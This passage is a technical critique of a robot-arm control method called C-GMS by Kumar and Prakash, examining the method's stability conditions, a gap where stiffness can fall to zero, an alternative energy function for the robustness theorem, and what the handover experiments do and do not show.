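The method, called C-GMS, sets D = αH + u² and K̇ + αḊ − 2αK = −w², where the learning algorithm chooses u and w. Squares are never negative, so every choice of u and w satisfies both conditions. Nothing has to be checked while the arm moves, so the certificate does not slow down a controller that runs 1,000 times a second.

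The construction's one gap is that it does not ensure K stays positive, as it must. Kumar and Prakash state that K always does, but with constant damping and w² = 40, a stiffness that starts at 200 falls to zero after about seven seconds. Computing the schedule in advance would reveal the problem.

A theorem also limits the tracking error when the arm's model or sensors are slightly wrong. It requires their combined effect to be a bounded force and both conditions to hold with some margin. The printed proof needs a further condition that forces K + αD to fall throughout the movement, although in the experiments the stiffness rose on the way around an obstacle. A different energy function makes this condition unnecessary. If x is the tracking error and v its rate of change, the energy

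½H(v + αx)² + ½(K + αD − α²H)x²

changes, without any disturbance, at the rate

−(D − αH)v² + ½(K̇ + αḊ − 2αK)x².

This is negative for any nonzero error if both conditions hold with a margin. The theorem therefore also covers schedules whose stiffness rises, as long as K and D stay within fixed positive limits.

Kumar and Prakash trained the controller on 600 simulated movements and then ran it on the real arm, which carried a stationery organizer around an obstacle to a seated person. When they removed the stability conditions for the second part of the movement, learning still lowered the cost, but the arm's motion became unstable.

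Five other movements were tested with the arm's torque limits cut in half. A governor that scales down u² and w² kept the motors within these limits every time, while three of the movements reached the limits without it. Typical tracking errors ranged from 2 millimetres to 3 centimetres along each axis. But stability here means only that errors stay bounded. If the governor had to reduce u² and w² to zero, a swinging arm would cross its path at the same speed every time and never settle, yet it would still satisfy both conditions.

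The stability proof assumes that nothing touches the arm, so it covers the movement towards the person but not the moment when the person takes the organizer. It also does not prove that the arm will miss the obstacle, since a stable arm would follow even a path that ran through it. The arm avoided the obstacle because Kumar and Prakash gave the learning algorithm the obstacle's position and a point to pass through. They measured the tracking errors but not the force that represents errors in the model and sensors, so the experiments do not show how large an error the theorem would allow on this arm.
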